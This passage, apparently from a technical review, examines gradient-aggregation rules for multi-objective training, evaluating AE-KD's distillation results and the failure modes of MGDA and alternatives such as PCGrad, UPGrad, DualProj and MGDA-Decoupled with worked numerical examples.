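| resnet56, CIFAR-100 | 25 | 75.04 | 75.62 | +0.58 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet, top-1 | 3 | 67.85 | 68.28 | +0.43 |
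| ResNet18, ImageNet, top-5 | 3 | 88.39 | 88.21 | −0.18 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet, top-1 | 5 | 68.18 | 69.14 | +0.96 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet, top-5 | 5 | 88.47 | 88.93 | +0.46 |

AE-KD did better in all 30 CIFAR comparisons that used only the teachers' output probabilities, with a median gain of 0.56 points. It also did better in all 30 that added a feature-map loss, where the largest gain was 3.63 points, for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 with 15 teachers.

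AE-KD also needed fewer teachers than AVER. With five, it brought resnet20 to 92.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which AVER reached only with 25. Since the teachers account for most of the extra computation, this may be the best practical argument for the method.

Under either rule, though, the student gained little of the ensemble's advantage. On CIFAR-100, a majority vote of 25 teachers was 80.01% accurate, compared with 72.41% for one teacher. Going from one teacher to 25 raised the resnet20 student's accuracy from 70.49% to 71.57% under AVER and to 71.84% under AE-KD.

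The ImageNet results are less consistent. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the right class has the highest probability, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the five highest. With three teachers, AE-KD raised top-1 accuracy but lowered top-5 accuracy to 88.21%, the same as with a single teacher. With five teachers, AE-KD did better on both measures.

### How the cap affected accuracy

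Du and colleagues also varied the cap C on each teacher's weight from 0.1 to 1, training resnet20 on CIFAR-10 with 10 and with 20 teachers. They found that middle values worked best, and singled out 0.5 for 20 teachers. That cap lets two teachers take all the weight, so the best setting allowed weights far from equal.

The C = 1 end of the sweep is the paper's only comparison with MGDA, and it favours the cap. Du and colleagues told a NeurIPS reviewer who asked for more analysis of C that they had seen similar patterns with other networks and ensemble sizes, but the sweep in the paper covers only this student and dataset.

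The paper does not state how C was chosen for the main results. It notes that the best value varies with the experimental setting, so the released code's default of 0.6 may not be the value used for the 2020 results.

The choice of C matters because AVER has no such parameter. If ten values of C were equally good and accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, the best of ten runs, one for each value, would beat the average run by about 0.37 points through luck. The average gain of resnet20 on CIFAR-100 was 0.38 points. If Du and colleagues used one value of C throughout, this concern mostly disappears. If they picked the value with the best test accuracy for each setting, the smaller gains could be an artefact of that selection.

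### Repeated runs

After the third reviewer asked for several runs of each experiment, with means and variances, Du and colleagues trained resnet20 on CIFAR-10 with five teachers under ten random seeds. AE-KD's mean accuracy was 92.49%, so the 92.50% in the main results was not due to a lucky seed.

Agree to Disagree reports the spread across its ten students as a "standard variance" of 0.02%, which is ambiguous. If this is a standard deviation, the students typically differed from their mean by only two test images, which would be remarkably consistent. If it is a variance, the standard deviation is about 0.14 points. In that case, if AVER varies as much, the difference between one run of each method has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The gain of 0.56 with five teachers is nearly three times that, so it is probably real. The gain of 0.24 with 25 teachers is much less certain.

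Du and colleagues did not repeat AVER and reported no repeated runs for CIFAR-100, where the noise may be larger. In *Knowledge Distillation from A Stronger Teacher* (2022), ordinary distillation from one resnet56 into a resnet20 on CIFAR-100 gave 70.66 ± 0.24% accuracy. If 0.24 points is the standard deviation of a single run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.34 points. AE-KD's gains for this student ranged from 0.19 to 0.59 points, all less than two standard deviations of that difference.

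AE-KD's consistent lead across settings is better evidence than any one of these gaps. If the two rules were equally good and the comparisons were independent, AE-KD would come out ahead in all 30 only about once in a billion times. Chance is still a poor explanation for the whole pattern even though the comparisons share teachers and so aren't independent. A tuning advantage, however, would favor the same rule in all of them.

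### Larger ensembles and stronger teachers

The same reviewer suspected that AVER would catch up with AE-KD, and even overtake it, as the number of teachers grew. For resnet20 on CIFAR-10, the gap had already narrowed from 0.56 points with five teachers to 0.24 with 25. Du and colleagues extended the experiment:

| Teachers | AVER (%) | AE-KD (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 92.59 | 92.77 | +0.18 |
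| 40 | 92.67 | 92.82 | +0.15 |
| 50 | 92.69 | 92.86 | +0.17 |

They described the gap as comparable and stable. It is stable from 30 teachers on, but it is less than a third of the gap with five teachers and too small to distinguish from zero with single runs. The reviewer predicted that AVER would overtake AE-KD, but it did not in this range.

The narrowing also seems to be specific to resnet20. The gap grew from 0.45 points with five teachers to 0.74 with 25 for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.21 to 0.47 for resnet56 on CIFAR-10.

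The reviewer was also concerned that the teachers were far below the state of the art. Du and colleagues replied with a CIFAR-10 test whose teachers used an architecture found by DARTS, a method that searches for network designs automatically. These teachers had 97.37% accuracy, compared with 93.94% for a resnet56. The resnet20 student reached 93.66% under AVER and 95.14% under AE-KD.

That gap of 1.48 points is by far the largest for resnet20 with output probabilities alone, and it would make AE-KD most useful with the teachers people would most want to distil. But this most favourable result is also one of the least documented. The reply did not give the number of teachers, the value of C or the number of runs, and the main text of the published paper includes the larger ensembles but neither the DARTS teachers nor the ten seeds.

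Another of the reviewer's questions led to a change in the results. In the submitted version, adding the feature-map loss to AE-KD helped on CIFAR-10 but hurt on CIFAR-100. Du and colleagues explained that they had tuned the coefficient of this loss on CIFAR-10, trying values from 0.1 to 1,000, and reused it on CIFAR-100. When they tuned it for CIFAR-100, resnet20 with five teachers reached 71.95% accuracy, the figure in the published paper, compared with 71.37% without feature maps. Tuning this one coefficient changed accuracy by as much as many of the gaps between AE-KD and AVER.

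### Results with a single teacher or none

The comparison with AVER shows which rule is better for a given ensemble but not whether the ensemble was worth using, and several results suggest it was not.

A second reviewer asked how AE-KD performs when the teachers have different architectures. Du and colleagues tested it with a resnet110, a wide residual network and a vgg13, which had accuracies between 74.31% and 75.61% on CIFAR-100. The resnet20 student reached 69.40% under AVER and 70.16% under AE-KD. This gain of 0.76 points is larger than any the student showed on CIFAR-100 when it learned from resnet56 teachers using output probabilities alone, which fits the idea that adaptive weights matter more when teachers differ.

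But the same student had reached 70.49% with a single resnet56 teacher, whose own accuracy was only 72.41%. The three stronger teachers therefore produced a less accurate student under either rule. Under AVER, the student barely improved on the 69.06% listed for a resnet20 without a teacher.

A stronger teacher does not reliably produce a better student, even when the student has only one teacher. In *Knowledge Distillation from A Stronger Teacher*, a ResNet18 reached 71.35% on ImageNet when it learned from a ResNet50 and 71.12% when it learned from a ResNet152, though the ResNet152 was about two points more accurate than the ResNet50. A student may do worse with a teacher whose outputs it cannot match closely. AE-KD may ease this problem by favouring mixtures near the student's own output, but it did not eliminate the problem in the mixed ensemble.

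Distillation often lowered the accuracy of resnet56 students on CIFAR-10. A resnet56 teacher trained on the labels reached 93.94%, while a student of the same architecture with one such teacher reached 92.58%. When students learned from output probabilities alone, they exceeded 93.94% only under AE-KD with 25 teachers, which reached 94.20%. On CIFAR-100, however, a single teacher raised the student's accuracy from 72.41% to 73.58%.

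MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 had the largest gains in the main results, but its accuracy without a teacher was unusually low at 75.97%, nearly 16 points below resnet20. Distillation from one teacher lowered it slightly, to 75.77%. The training settings may have been wrong for this student. Its two-point gain is therefore weak evidence of how much AE-KD would help a well-trained one.

### ResNet18 on ImageNet

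The ImageNet students also fall short of a published baseline. PyTorch's *resnet18* documentation page lists 69.76% top-1 and 89.08% top-5 accuracy for a ResNet18 trained in the ordinary way. The best AE-KD student, with five teachers, reached 69.14% and 88.93%. Du and colleagues do not report a result for a ResNet18 trained on labels alone under their own settings.

Ordinary distillation from one ResNet50 teacher reached 71.35%, more than two points above AE-KD's result with five. The students' accuracy was therefore probably limited by the training procedure rather than the weighting of the teachers.

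Du and colleagues write that they followed the settings in *Correlation Congruence for Knowledge Distillation* (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2019). Peng and colleagues had trained a different student, a MobileNetV2 of half the usual width, and distillation from a ResNet50 raised its accuracy from 64.2% to 66.7%. The settings can therefore work for distillation, but Peng and colleagues gave the label loss a weight of zero.

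That detail could explain much of the shortfall. In *Knowledge Distillation from A Stronger Teacher*, removing the label loss from ordinary distillation lowered a ResNet18's accuracy from 71.21% to 68.12%, with a ResNet34 as the teacher. That is close to the 67.81% that Du and colleagues obtained with one teacher. But the loss they state includes a label term, and their paper does not make clear whether they dropped it on ImageNet.

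The gain of 0.96 points over AVER is still valid if both methods used the same settings, but it may or may not appear in a training procedure that already brings the student above 71%.

### Conflict and other explanations for the gains

Du and colleagues did not compare AE-KD with any other gradient aggregation rule, apart from the C = 1 end of the sweep. They also did not compare it with OKDDip, which uses attention to weight networks while they train together. When the second reviewer asked how the two methods differ, Du and colleagues explained the differences but did not run a test.

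Agree to Disagree also never measures how often the teachers conflict, although conflict is the main reason it gives for the method. It reports no inner products between the teachers' gradients, no weights, and no count of the steps on which AVER would have raised a teacher's loss. AE-KD computes the inner products anyway, so recording them would have taken little extra work.

There is some reason to think that conflict was rare. At the student's logits, the gradients for teachers a and b have the inner product

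⟨pˢ − p_a, pˢ − p_b⟩ / T² = (|pˢ − p_a|² + |pˢ − p_b|² − |p_a − p_b|²) / (2T²)

The two teachers therefore conflict only when the student's squared distances from them add up to less than the squared distance between them. With two classes, for example, teachers that give the first class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 conflict only while the student's probability lies between those values. For a batch, the same condition applies to the squared distances summed over the images.

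A small student may rarely match its teachers closely enough for this to happen. The large gain from majority voting shows that the teachers disagree on test images, but distillation uses the training images, and the teachers probably agree more on those because they have all learned from them.

If conflict was rare, the gains must have another cause. One may be AE-KD's shorter combined gradient, which gives the correct labels more relative weight. The paper does not include an AVER run with a distillation coefficient below the 0.9 used on CIFAR, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from this change in weighting.

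## What happens when one objective dominates

AE-KD's updates are short because the minimum-norm rule gives more weight to shorter gradients. When two gradients differ greatly in length, the objective with the shorter gradient can dominate under this rule, while the one with the longer gradient can dominate under averaging.

Take the earlier gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1) and multiply the first loss by ten. The gradients are now g₁ = (20, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1):

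| Rule | Weights | d | Inner product with g₁ | Inner product with g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50, 0.50 | (9.5, 0.5) | 190 | −9 |
| MGDA | 0.05, 0.95 | (0.045, 0.950) | 0.905 | 0.905 |

The average gradient points nearly along g₁, so a small step lowers L₁ quickly and raises L₂. MGDA lowers both losses at the same rate, but it gives 95% of the weight to g₂, and its combined gradient is at an angle of 87 degrees to g₁. A step of length 0.01 along −g₁ would lower L₁ by 0.2, while an MGDA step of the same length lowers it by less than 0.01.

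The reason is that MGDA equalises the gains, and a long gradient needs little weight to gain as much as a short one. *Elastic Multi-Gradient Descent for Parallel Continual Learning* (2024) points out that with two objectives the longer gradient always gets the smaller weight. When neither weight is clipped, the two-objective formula gives the gap exactly:

λ₂ − λ₁ = (|g₁|² − |g₂|²) / |g₁ − g₂|²

Here that is (400 − 2)/442, or about 0.90.

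### A short gradient can take all the weight

This can matter even when the gradients do not conflict. With g₁ = (4, 1) and g₂ = (1, 0), MGDA gives g₂ all the weight, so d = (1, 0). The second parameter does not change, although moving it would lower L₁ without changing L₂ to first order. The inner products with g₁ and g₂ are 4 and 1 for d, and 10.5 and 2.5 for the plain average, (2.5, 0.5). At the same step size, averaging therefore lowers both losses about two and a half times as fast, mostly because its update is longer. If both updates had length 1, the inner products would be 4.0 and 1.0 under MGDA and 4.1 and 0.98 under averaging.

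With g₁ as the longer gradient and φ as the angle between the two, the earlier condition for g₁ to get no weight becomes

length of g₂ ≤ length of g₁ × cos φ

MGDA leaves out g₁ when the cosine of the angle between g₁ and g₂ is above |g₂|/|g₁|, and averaging raises L₂ when the cosine is below −|g₂|/|g₁|. If g₁ is ten times as long as g₂, MGDA leaves out g₁ when the angle is below about 84 degrees, and averaging raises L₂ when it is above about 96 degrees.

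A short gradient is also weak evidence that an objective should get the weight. The objective may be close to its minimum, or its labels may be noisy. Suppose a network gives the positive class a probability of 0.5 on images that are all positive. With correct labels, the average gradient at the logit is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the average label is 0.6 and the gradient is only −0.1. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024) notes that noisy tasks tend to have flatter losses, so MGDA can put all its weight on them. It attributes this to the Frank-Wolfe solver, but any exact solver would return the same update.

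The imbalance appears on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor photographs used to train one network to label regions, estimate depth and predict surface normals (the direction each surface faces). *MaxGNR* (2023) tracked the task weights during training and found that MGDA's weights made the network focus only on surface normals. With equal weights, performance on that task dropped sharply. MGDA therefore favored the task that did badly under averaging, much as in the example with (20, 0) and (−1, 1).

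Per-task results from Zhang and colleagues fit this picture, with one complication. They compared MGDA with a warm-start version:

| NYUv2 measure | MGDA | MGDA with warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation score (higher is better) | 30.47 | 40.57 |
| Absolute depth error (lower is better) | 0.607 | 0.524 |
| Mean surface-normal error, degrees (lower is better) | 24.88 | 25.21 |

MGDA did better on surface normals by a third of a degree and worse on segmentation by ten points. But Zhang and colleagues designed the warm start to keep each update close to MGDA's exact direction, and it made the results more balanced. The minimum-norm rule therefore can't fully explain the imbalance, and noise in the weights may account for part of it. On the Cityscapes street scenes, MGDA was worse than the warm-start version at both segmentation and depth.

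### One finished objective can stop the rest

MGDA stops when any gradient reaches zero, as in the earlier example with L₁ = x² and L₂ = (y − 1)². Well before that point, the objective with the least room to improve limits progress on the other. Suppose training starts at x = 1 and y = 5, where the losses are 1 and 16. The two gradients are at right angles, so both weights are positive and both losses fall at the same rate. L₁ can fall only by 1. With very small steps, L₂ therefore also falls by 1, and training ends at x = 0 and y ≈ 4.87 with L₂ = 15.

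*Toward Finding Strong Pareto Optimal Policies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Le and Ta, 2024) describes an extreme case. Adding a constant objective, whose gradient is zero everywhere, makes every point Pareto stationary, so MGDA never takes a step. In a small convex test problem, MGDA also got stuck when combined with Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales each entry of the update.

Their fix, MGDA++, drops every gradient shorter than a threshold and applies the minimum-norm rule to the others. In the example, a threshold of 0.1 drops L₁'s gradient once x falls below 0.05, and L₁ then no longer limits the decrease in L₂.

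Le and Ta tested this on grid worlds in which each agent earns 10 points for reaching its own goal and loses 0.1 for each collision. Each agent trained with all the agents' rewards as objectives. In one world, two agents occupy separate corridors, and the second has twice as far to go. The first agent scored 10.0 under MGDA and the second scored −1.1, averaged over three runs. Both scored 10.0 under MGDA++. Agents trained only on their own rewards also scored about 10, so combining the rewards caused the second agent's failure.

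Another world did require cooperation, because each agent needed the other to open its door. The first agent scored 10.0 and the second −17.7 with MGDA, compared with 10.0 and 9.8 with MGDA++. None of the methods that trained each agent on its own reward solved this world for both agents.

MGDA++ does not guarantee common descent, because a dropped objective can get worse until its gradient exceeds the threshold again. The threshold also depends on the units of the losses. For two smooth convex objectives, Le and Ta prove that suitable step sizes lead to points that are Pareto optimal or nearly so. The proof does not extend to three or more objectives, because the remaining gradients can nearly cancel even when each is large. MGDA++ can also miss Pareto optimal points where one objective is already at its minimum.

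Training can stall even when no objective has finished. Hu and Yu (2025), in *Leveraging Variable Sparsity to Refine Pareto Stationarity in Multi-Objective Optimization*, study objectives that each depend on only some of the parameters. One of their examples has four:

L₁ = w₀² + w₁²

L₂ = (w₀ − 1)² + w₂²

L₃ = (w₀ − 2)² + w₃²

Starting from (1.5, 1, 0.1, 0.1), MGDA ends at (1.5, 1, 0, 0), where the losses are 3.25, 0.25 and 0.25. There the gradients of L₂ and L₃ with respect to w₀ are equal and opposite, so weighting each loss by one half gives d = 0. Moving w₁ to zero would lower L₁ to 2.25 without affecting the other two losses. But MGDA leaves w₁ at 1 because it applies the same loss weights to every parameter, and the weight on L₁ is zero.

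Applying the rule to each parameter separately solves this example but can stop too early in others. With L₁ = (w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² and L₂ = (w₁ − w₂)² + w₂², it can stop at any point where w₁ = w₂, although both losses are lowest at (0, 0).

Hu and Yu therefore choose the blocks from a graph that links each objective to the parameters it uses. They merge the parameters on any cycle into one block and repeat this until no cycles remain. They then apply the minimum-norm rule within each block, using only the objectives that depend on it. Any point where this method stops is Pareto optimal if every objective is strictly convex in all the parameters of the blocks it depends on, including parameters that the objective does not itself use.

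On a problem with two objectives and three parameters, MGDA ended at a stationary but non-optimal point from 372 of 512 starting points. The block method reached the Pareto front from all of them. In a test with a linear model of Californian house prices, it improved on MGDA's final solution in 18 of 20 trials.

The gain disappears when the objectives share most of their parameters. In random problems with 100 objectives and 100 parameters, all the objectives merged into one block once each used about 7% of the parameters. In distillation, every teacher's loss depends on all of the student's parameters, so the method reduces to MGDA.

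### Opposed gradients shrink the update

Two nearly opposite gradients pull the shortest weighted average towards zero, whatever the other objectives need. Take the gradients (1, 0.1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0.1). MGDA gives the first and third a weight of one half each and the second nothing:

| Rule | d | Inner products with the three gradients | Length of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | (0, 0.1) | 0.01, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.10 |
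| MGDA with a cap of 0.4 | (0.20, 0.28) | 0.23, 0.48, −0.17 | 0.34 |
| DualProj | (0.04, 0.43) | 0.09, 0.47, 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Plain average | (0.33, 0.40) | 0.37, 0.73, −0.29 | 0.52 |

The cap makes the update more than three times as long but raises the third loss. DualProj uses the vector closest to the average gradient among those that conflict with no gradient. Its update is even longer, and it raises no loss to first order. MGDA's update is therefore short because MGDA chooses the shortest vector, not because it requires common descent.

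Hu and colleagues tested this in 2026 with federated learning, in which several clients train one shared model on their own data and a server combines their gradients. Ten clients each held 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the mix of classes differed between clients. In every epoch, an attacker picked a client at random, reversed its gradient, added noise and submitted the result. The model was a small convolutional network, trained for 1,000 epochs on full batches.

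The clients' average accuracy was 54.1% without an attacker and fell to 21.1% with one under MGDA, which gave the opposed gradients weights near one half and made very short updates. Capping each weight at 0.1 brought accuracy under attack back to 51.5%. Without an attack, MGDA performed about equally well with or without the cap.

Hu and colleagues found that lower caps gave higher accuracy and more severe conflict. Some of that conflict is welcome, because when an attacker submits the exact reverse of a client's gradient, any update that helps that client must conflict with the attacker's gradient. But the cap doesn't distinguish attackers from honest clients with unusual data.

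The result is limited evidence for capping, because Hu and colleagues list no result for the plain average and it is unclear whether the capped rule does any better. If the attacker's gradient is added to the clients' ten, equal weights would be 0.091, barely below the cap of 0.1. If it replaces one of the ten, the cap forces equal weights. A version of DualProj also reached 51.5%, which suggests that the clients could recover without giving up common descent. The experiment does support including the cap in the minimisation, which worked better at a limit of 0.2 than clipping MGDA's weights afterwards.

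A cap also limits the wrong quantity when the gradients differ greatly in length, because limiting the short gradient's weight gives more weight to the long one, which already contributes far more per unit of weight. For example, with g₁ = (20, 0), g₂ = (−1, 1) and AE-KD's default cap of 0.6, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6 and d = (7.4, 0.6). The inner product of d and g₂ is −6.8, so the capped rule raises L₂ almost as fast as averaging does. Any cap below about 0.91 raises L₂ here.

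### Multiplying a loss by a constant

Multiplying a loss by a positive constant can change MGDA's direction, even though it doesn't change where the loss has its minimum or which directions lower it. The table below shows this for the original gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1), with L₁ multiplied by a constant and MGDA's update scaled to length 1. The last two columns show how fast each loss falls, with L₁ in its original units.

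| L₁ multiplied by | Direction of d | Fall in original L₁ | Fall in L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.64, 0.77) | 1.28 | 0.13 |
| 1 | (0.32, 0.95) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10 | (0.05, 1.00) | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 100 | (0.005, 1.00) | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Because MGDA reduces both losses by the same amount, in whatever units they are given, multiplying L₁ by ten cuts its relative gain to a tenth of L₂'s. Averaging instead turns towards g₁. As the constant multiplying L₁ goes from zero to infinity, MGDA's direction turns from perpendicular to g₂ to perpendicular to g₁, covering every common descent direction for these two gradients. The guarantee of common descent holds throughout, but the units of the losses determine which direction MGDA picks. MGDA therefore avoids the need to set weights in advance only if the losses already have sensible units.

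Désidéri encountered this problem in engineering simulations that divide a domain into parts and match them where they meet. *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) for Pareto-Front Identification* (2014) reports that scaling was important in the experiments, and describes several variants of the algorithm. MGDA-II builds the descent direction by making the gradients perpendicular one at a time, using a special normalisation. MGDA-IIb adjusts that normalisation.

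MGDA-IV scales each objective's gradient using its Hessian, the matrix of the objective's second derivatives. This helps because, for a quadratic loss in one parameter, the gradient divided by the second derivative is the distance to the minimum. But a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Désidéri also proposes estimating the Hessians from successive gradients, which avoids computing second derivatives, but the matrices are still large without further approximation.

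### Dividing the gradients first

The usual remedy for deep networks takes less computation. It divides each gradient by a positive number sₘ, then applies the minimum-norm rule to the scaled gradients. LibMTL, an open-source library for multi-task learning, can divide by the gradient's length, the loss, or the product of the two.

Common descent survives the division. If d is the shortest weighted average of the scaled gradients gₘ/sₘ, the earlier proof gives ⟨gₘ/sₘ, d⟩ ≥ |d|², and therefore

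⟨gₘ, d⟩ ≥ sₘ|d|²

The two sides are equal for every objective with positive weight. Each of those losses thus falls at a rate proportional to its divisor, so choosing a divisor means choosing how to share out the gains. For g₁ = (20, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), with current losses of 10 and 1, the options compare as follows:

| Divisor | Direction of d | Fall in L₁ for each unit of fall in L₂ | Does multiplying a loss by a constant change the direction? |
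|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.05, 1.00) | 1 | Yes |
| Length of the gradient | (0.38, 0.92) | 14 | No |
| Loss | (0.32, 0.95) | 10 | No |
| Loss × length | (0.66, 0.75) | 141 | Yes |

Dividing each gradient by its length gives them all length 1. With two objectives, the minimum-norm weights are then always one half each, so MGDA and averaging give the same result, and their opposite failures disappear. The two methods can still differ when there are more objectives.

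Dividing each gradient by its length discards the information in that length. An almost finished objective then counts as much as one that has barely started, and if its gradient is mostly noise, the division scales that noise up to the same length as the other gradients. Le and Ta add that the support for normalising is largely empirical, with little theory behind it.

Unit gradients also don't shrink near a minimum, so a fixed step size can keep overshooting. *Dual-Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* (2023) addresses this for a plain sum of normalised gradients by multiplying them all by a common factor. Of the factors it tested, the length of the longest original gradient worked best. Unless the normalised gradients cancel, the update then stays large until every task's gradient is short.

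Dividing each gradient gₘ by its loss Lₘ gives the gradient of log Lₘ, so the rule equalises percentage falls in the losses instead of absolute ones. In the example with L₁ = x² and L₂ = (y − 1)², both losses shrink by the same proportion, and training moves in a straight line from (1, 5) to the joint minimum at (0, 1).

This assumes that each loss can reach zero. Cross-entropy with a soft teacher can't, since its minimum is the entropy of the teacher's output. For the earlier softened probabilities of 59%, 28% and 13%, that minimum is about 0.93, so a student that matched this teacher perfectly would still appear to have a lot left to learn from it. Subtracting each teacher's entropy from its loss would fix this without changing the gradients.

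Dividing by both quantities leaves a vector of length 1/Lₘ, so the objective with the highest loss tends to get the most weight. This may be desirable, but it makes the result depend on the losses' units again, now in the opposite direction. Multiplying a loss by ten makes its vector ten times shorter and increases its share of the gains.

### Using the loss as a measure of progress

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, try to keep the information that normalising by length removes. Their method chooses the weights from the gradients divided by their losses but applies those weights to the original gradients:

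minimise over λ: |λ₁g₁/L₁ + … + λ_M g_M/L_M|, with every λₘ ≥ 0 and the λₘ adding up to 1

d = λ₁g₁ + … + λ_M g_M

An objective gets a large weight when its loss is high relative to the length of its gradient. If the lowest possible loss is near zero, this ratio is a rough estimate of the distance to the minimum. For a quadratic loss with the same curvature in every direction, it is exactly half that distance. The method therefore favours objectives that seem far from their minimum.

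Applying the weights to the original gradients does not guarantee a shared descent direction, although the paper describes the result as one. With g₁ = (20, 0), g₂ = (−1, 1) and losses of 10 and 1, the scaled gradients are (2, 0) and (−1, 1), and the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The update is (7.4, 0.6), which raises L₂, as a cap of 0.6 did. Applying the same weights to the scaled gradients would give (0.2, 0.6), which lowers both losses.

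Vári-Kakas and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with two parameters, in which both losses are lowest at the same point, (0, 1). The first loss is a simple bowl, and the second is a steep valley along the unit circle. At the start the losses are almost equal, at 2.08 and 2.16, but the second gradient is about eight times as long. MGDA-Decoupled came within 0.01 of the minimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for normalising the gradients by length and 1,201 for equal weights. Plain MGDA stalled near the circle, where the second gradient vanishes.

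The main experiments trained two small language models, Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with direct preference optimization (DPO). This method uses pairs of responses and trains the model to favour the preferred one more strongly than a frozen copy of the starting model does. The data came from UltraFeedback, which rates responses on four qualities, and each quality supplied one objective. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with the highest-rated response to each test prompt. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

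| Model and quality | Starting model | Equal weights | Normalised by length | MGDA-Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, instruction following | 4.7 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemma, honesty | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Gemma, helpfulness | 17.7 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 19.4 |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 11.3 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen, instruction following | −57.4 | −53.4 | −52.7 | −52.0 |
| Qwen, honesty | −45.2 | −44.5 | −42.6 | −43.7 |
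| Qwen, helpfulness | −61.4 | −57.4 | −56.8 | −57.1 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | −54.9 | −51.7 | −51.0 | −51.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights in all eight comparisons, but by only 0.3 to 1.4 points. Normalising by length did better on three of the four qualities for Qwen but barely changed Gemma's scores. In a separate judgement of overall quality, MGDA-Decoupled improved on the starting models by 2.3 points for Gemma and 4.7 for Qwen, the largest gains of any method tested. The significance tests compare each method with the starting model, so they don't show that MGDA-Decoupled is better than equal weights.

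Vári-Kakas and colleagues acknowledge that these objectives may not conflict much, since all four use the same prompts and responses and DPO pulls every objective towards the same starting model. They also attribute part of the method's success to all four losses having the same form, which makes their values comparable. Loss values would not be comparable in this way for a mixture such as segmentation and depth.

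The language-model experiments also leave out plain MGDA, so it is hard to tell how much dividing by the loss contributed to the results. At the start of DPO training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every objective's loss is log 2, or about 0.69. When all the losses are equal, MGDA-Decoupled gives the same update as MGDA. Their updates differ only when the losses become unequal, and the paper doesn't report how much the losses differed.

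## Other aggregation rules on the same conflict

For the gradients g₁ = (20, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), the plain average lowers L₁ quickly but raises L₂, while MGDA lowers both at the same slow rate. Most other rules fall between these two and differ mainly in how much the longer gradient influences the update.

### Removing the conflicting part

PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", edits each gradient before averaging. When g₁ and g₂ conflict, the rule of Yu and colleagues removes from g₁ the part that points against g₂:

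g₁′ = g₁ − (⟨g₁, g₂⟩ / |g₂|²) g₂

The result is perpendicular to g₂. PCGrad edits g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁, and leaves gradients that don't conflict unchanged. In the example ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ is −20, so

g₁′ = (20, 0) + 10 × (−1, 1) = (10, 10)

g₂′ = (−1, 1) + 0.05 × (20, 0) = (0, 1)

Their average is d = (5, 5.5), whose inner products with g₁ and g₂ are 100 and 0.5. Both losses fall. (Some versions add the edited gradients instead of averaging them, which only makes d longer.)

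These inner products follow a simple formula. Since g₂′ is perpendicular to g₁, only g₁′ contributes to the gain of L₁, and the same holds the other way round. With φ for the angle between the gradients, the two gains are

½|g₁|² sin²φ and ½|g₂|² sin²φ

L₁ therefore falls 200 times as fast as L₂, which is the ratio of the gradients' squared lengths. L₂ falls at a rate of 0.5 whatever the length of g₁, including in the original pair, where g₁ = (2, 0). PCGrad prevents a dominant gradient from raising the other loss, but the dominant gradient still supplies most of the update. The dominant gradient can also slow the decrease in L₂ indirectly, because a longer update usually needs a smaller step size.

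Yu and colleagues prove that, for two tasks, one PCGrad step can leave a lower total loss than one step along the plain sum. The gradients must conflict enough for their difference in length, the total loss must curve sharply along the step, and the step size must satisfy

η ≥ 2 / (ℓ − ξS)

Here S is the smoothness constant of the total loss, ℓ is a lower bound on its curvature along the step, and ξ is computed from the two gradients and is about 0.61 for the example. The last condition is odd because it requires η to be above 2/ℓ, and on a quadratic loss a plain gradient step that long raises the total loss. The theorem therefore covers cases where the plain step overshoots. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad may also do better with shorter steps. With very short steps, though, the plain sum always lowers the total loss at least as fast as PCGrad does for an update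 of the same length.

Quinton and Rey's UPGrad (unconflicting projection of gradients) extends the idea to any number of objectives. It replaces each gradient with the nearest vector that conflicts with none of the gradients, then averages the results. With two objectives this gives the same direction as PCGrad, so the example again yields (5, 5.5). DualProj averages first and then projects. It returns (5, 5), which leaves L₂ unchanged to first order.

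Computing the projection directly would mean searching over all the parameters. Quinton and Rey show that it is enough to find the shortest weighted sum of the gradients in which gₘ has weight at least 1 and the others have weight at least 0. For g₁ in the example, the best weights are 1 and 10, which give (10, 10). Finding the weights is a small quadratic problem in M variables, and UPGrad solves one for each objective.

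UPGrad is also linear under scaling, meaning that multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies its projected gradient by the same constant and leaves the others unchanged. A gradient that shrinks to zero therefore drops out of the average without stopping the rest. In the earlier example with L₁ = x² and L₂ = (y − 1)², MGDA stops at x = 0, y = 5, while UPGrad returns (0, 4) and keeps lowering L₂. For smooth convex losses, Quinton and Rey prove that UPGrad converges to the Pareto front if the front is bounded and the weights stay bounded. This is stronger than convergence to a Pareto stationary point.

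Quinton and Rey call training with any aggregator Jacobian descent, after the Jacobian matrix whose rows are the gradients. In one application, they treat the loss on each training image as a separate objective. They trained small networks on 1,024 images from each of six datasets, in batches of 32, and tuned the learning rate separately for each rule. UPGrad lowered the average training loss in fewer steps than plain averaging on all six datasets, which is surprising because averaging directly minimises that loss. They suggest that UPGrad keeps easy examples from outweighing hard ones early in training. They didn't measure accuracy on new images.

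### Staying near the average

CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent) looks for the update that most helps the objective that gains least, as MGDA does, but only among vectors close to the average gradient g₀. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, define it as

maximise over d: min(⟨g₁, d⟩, …, ⟨g_M, d⟩), subject to |d − g₀| ≤ c|g₀|

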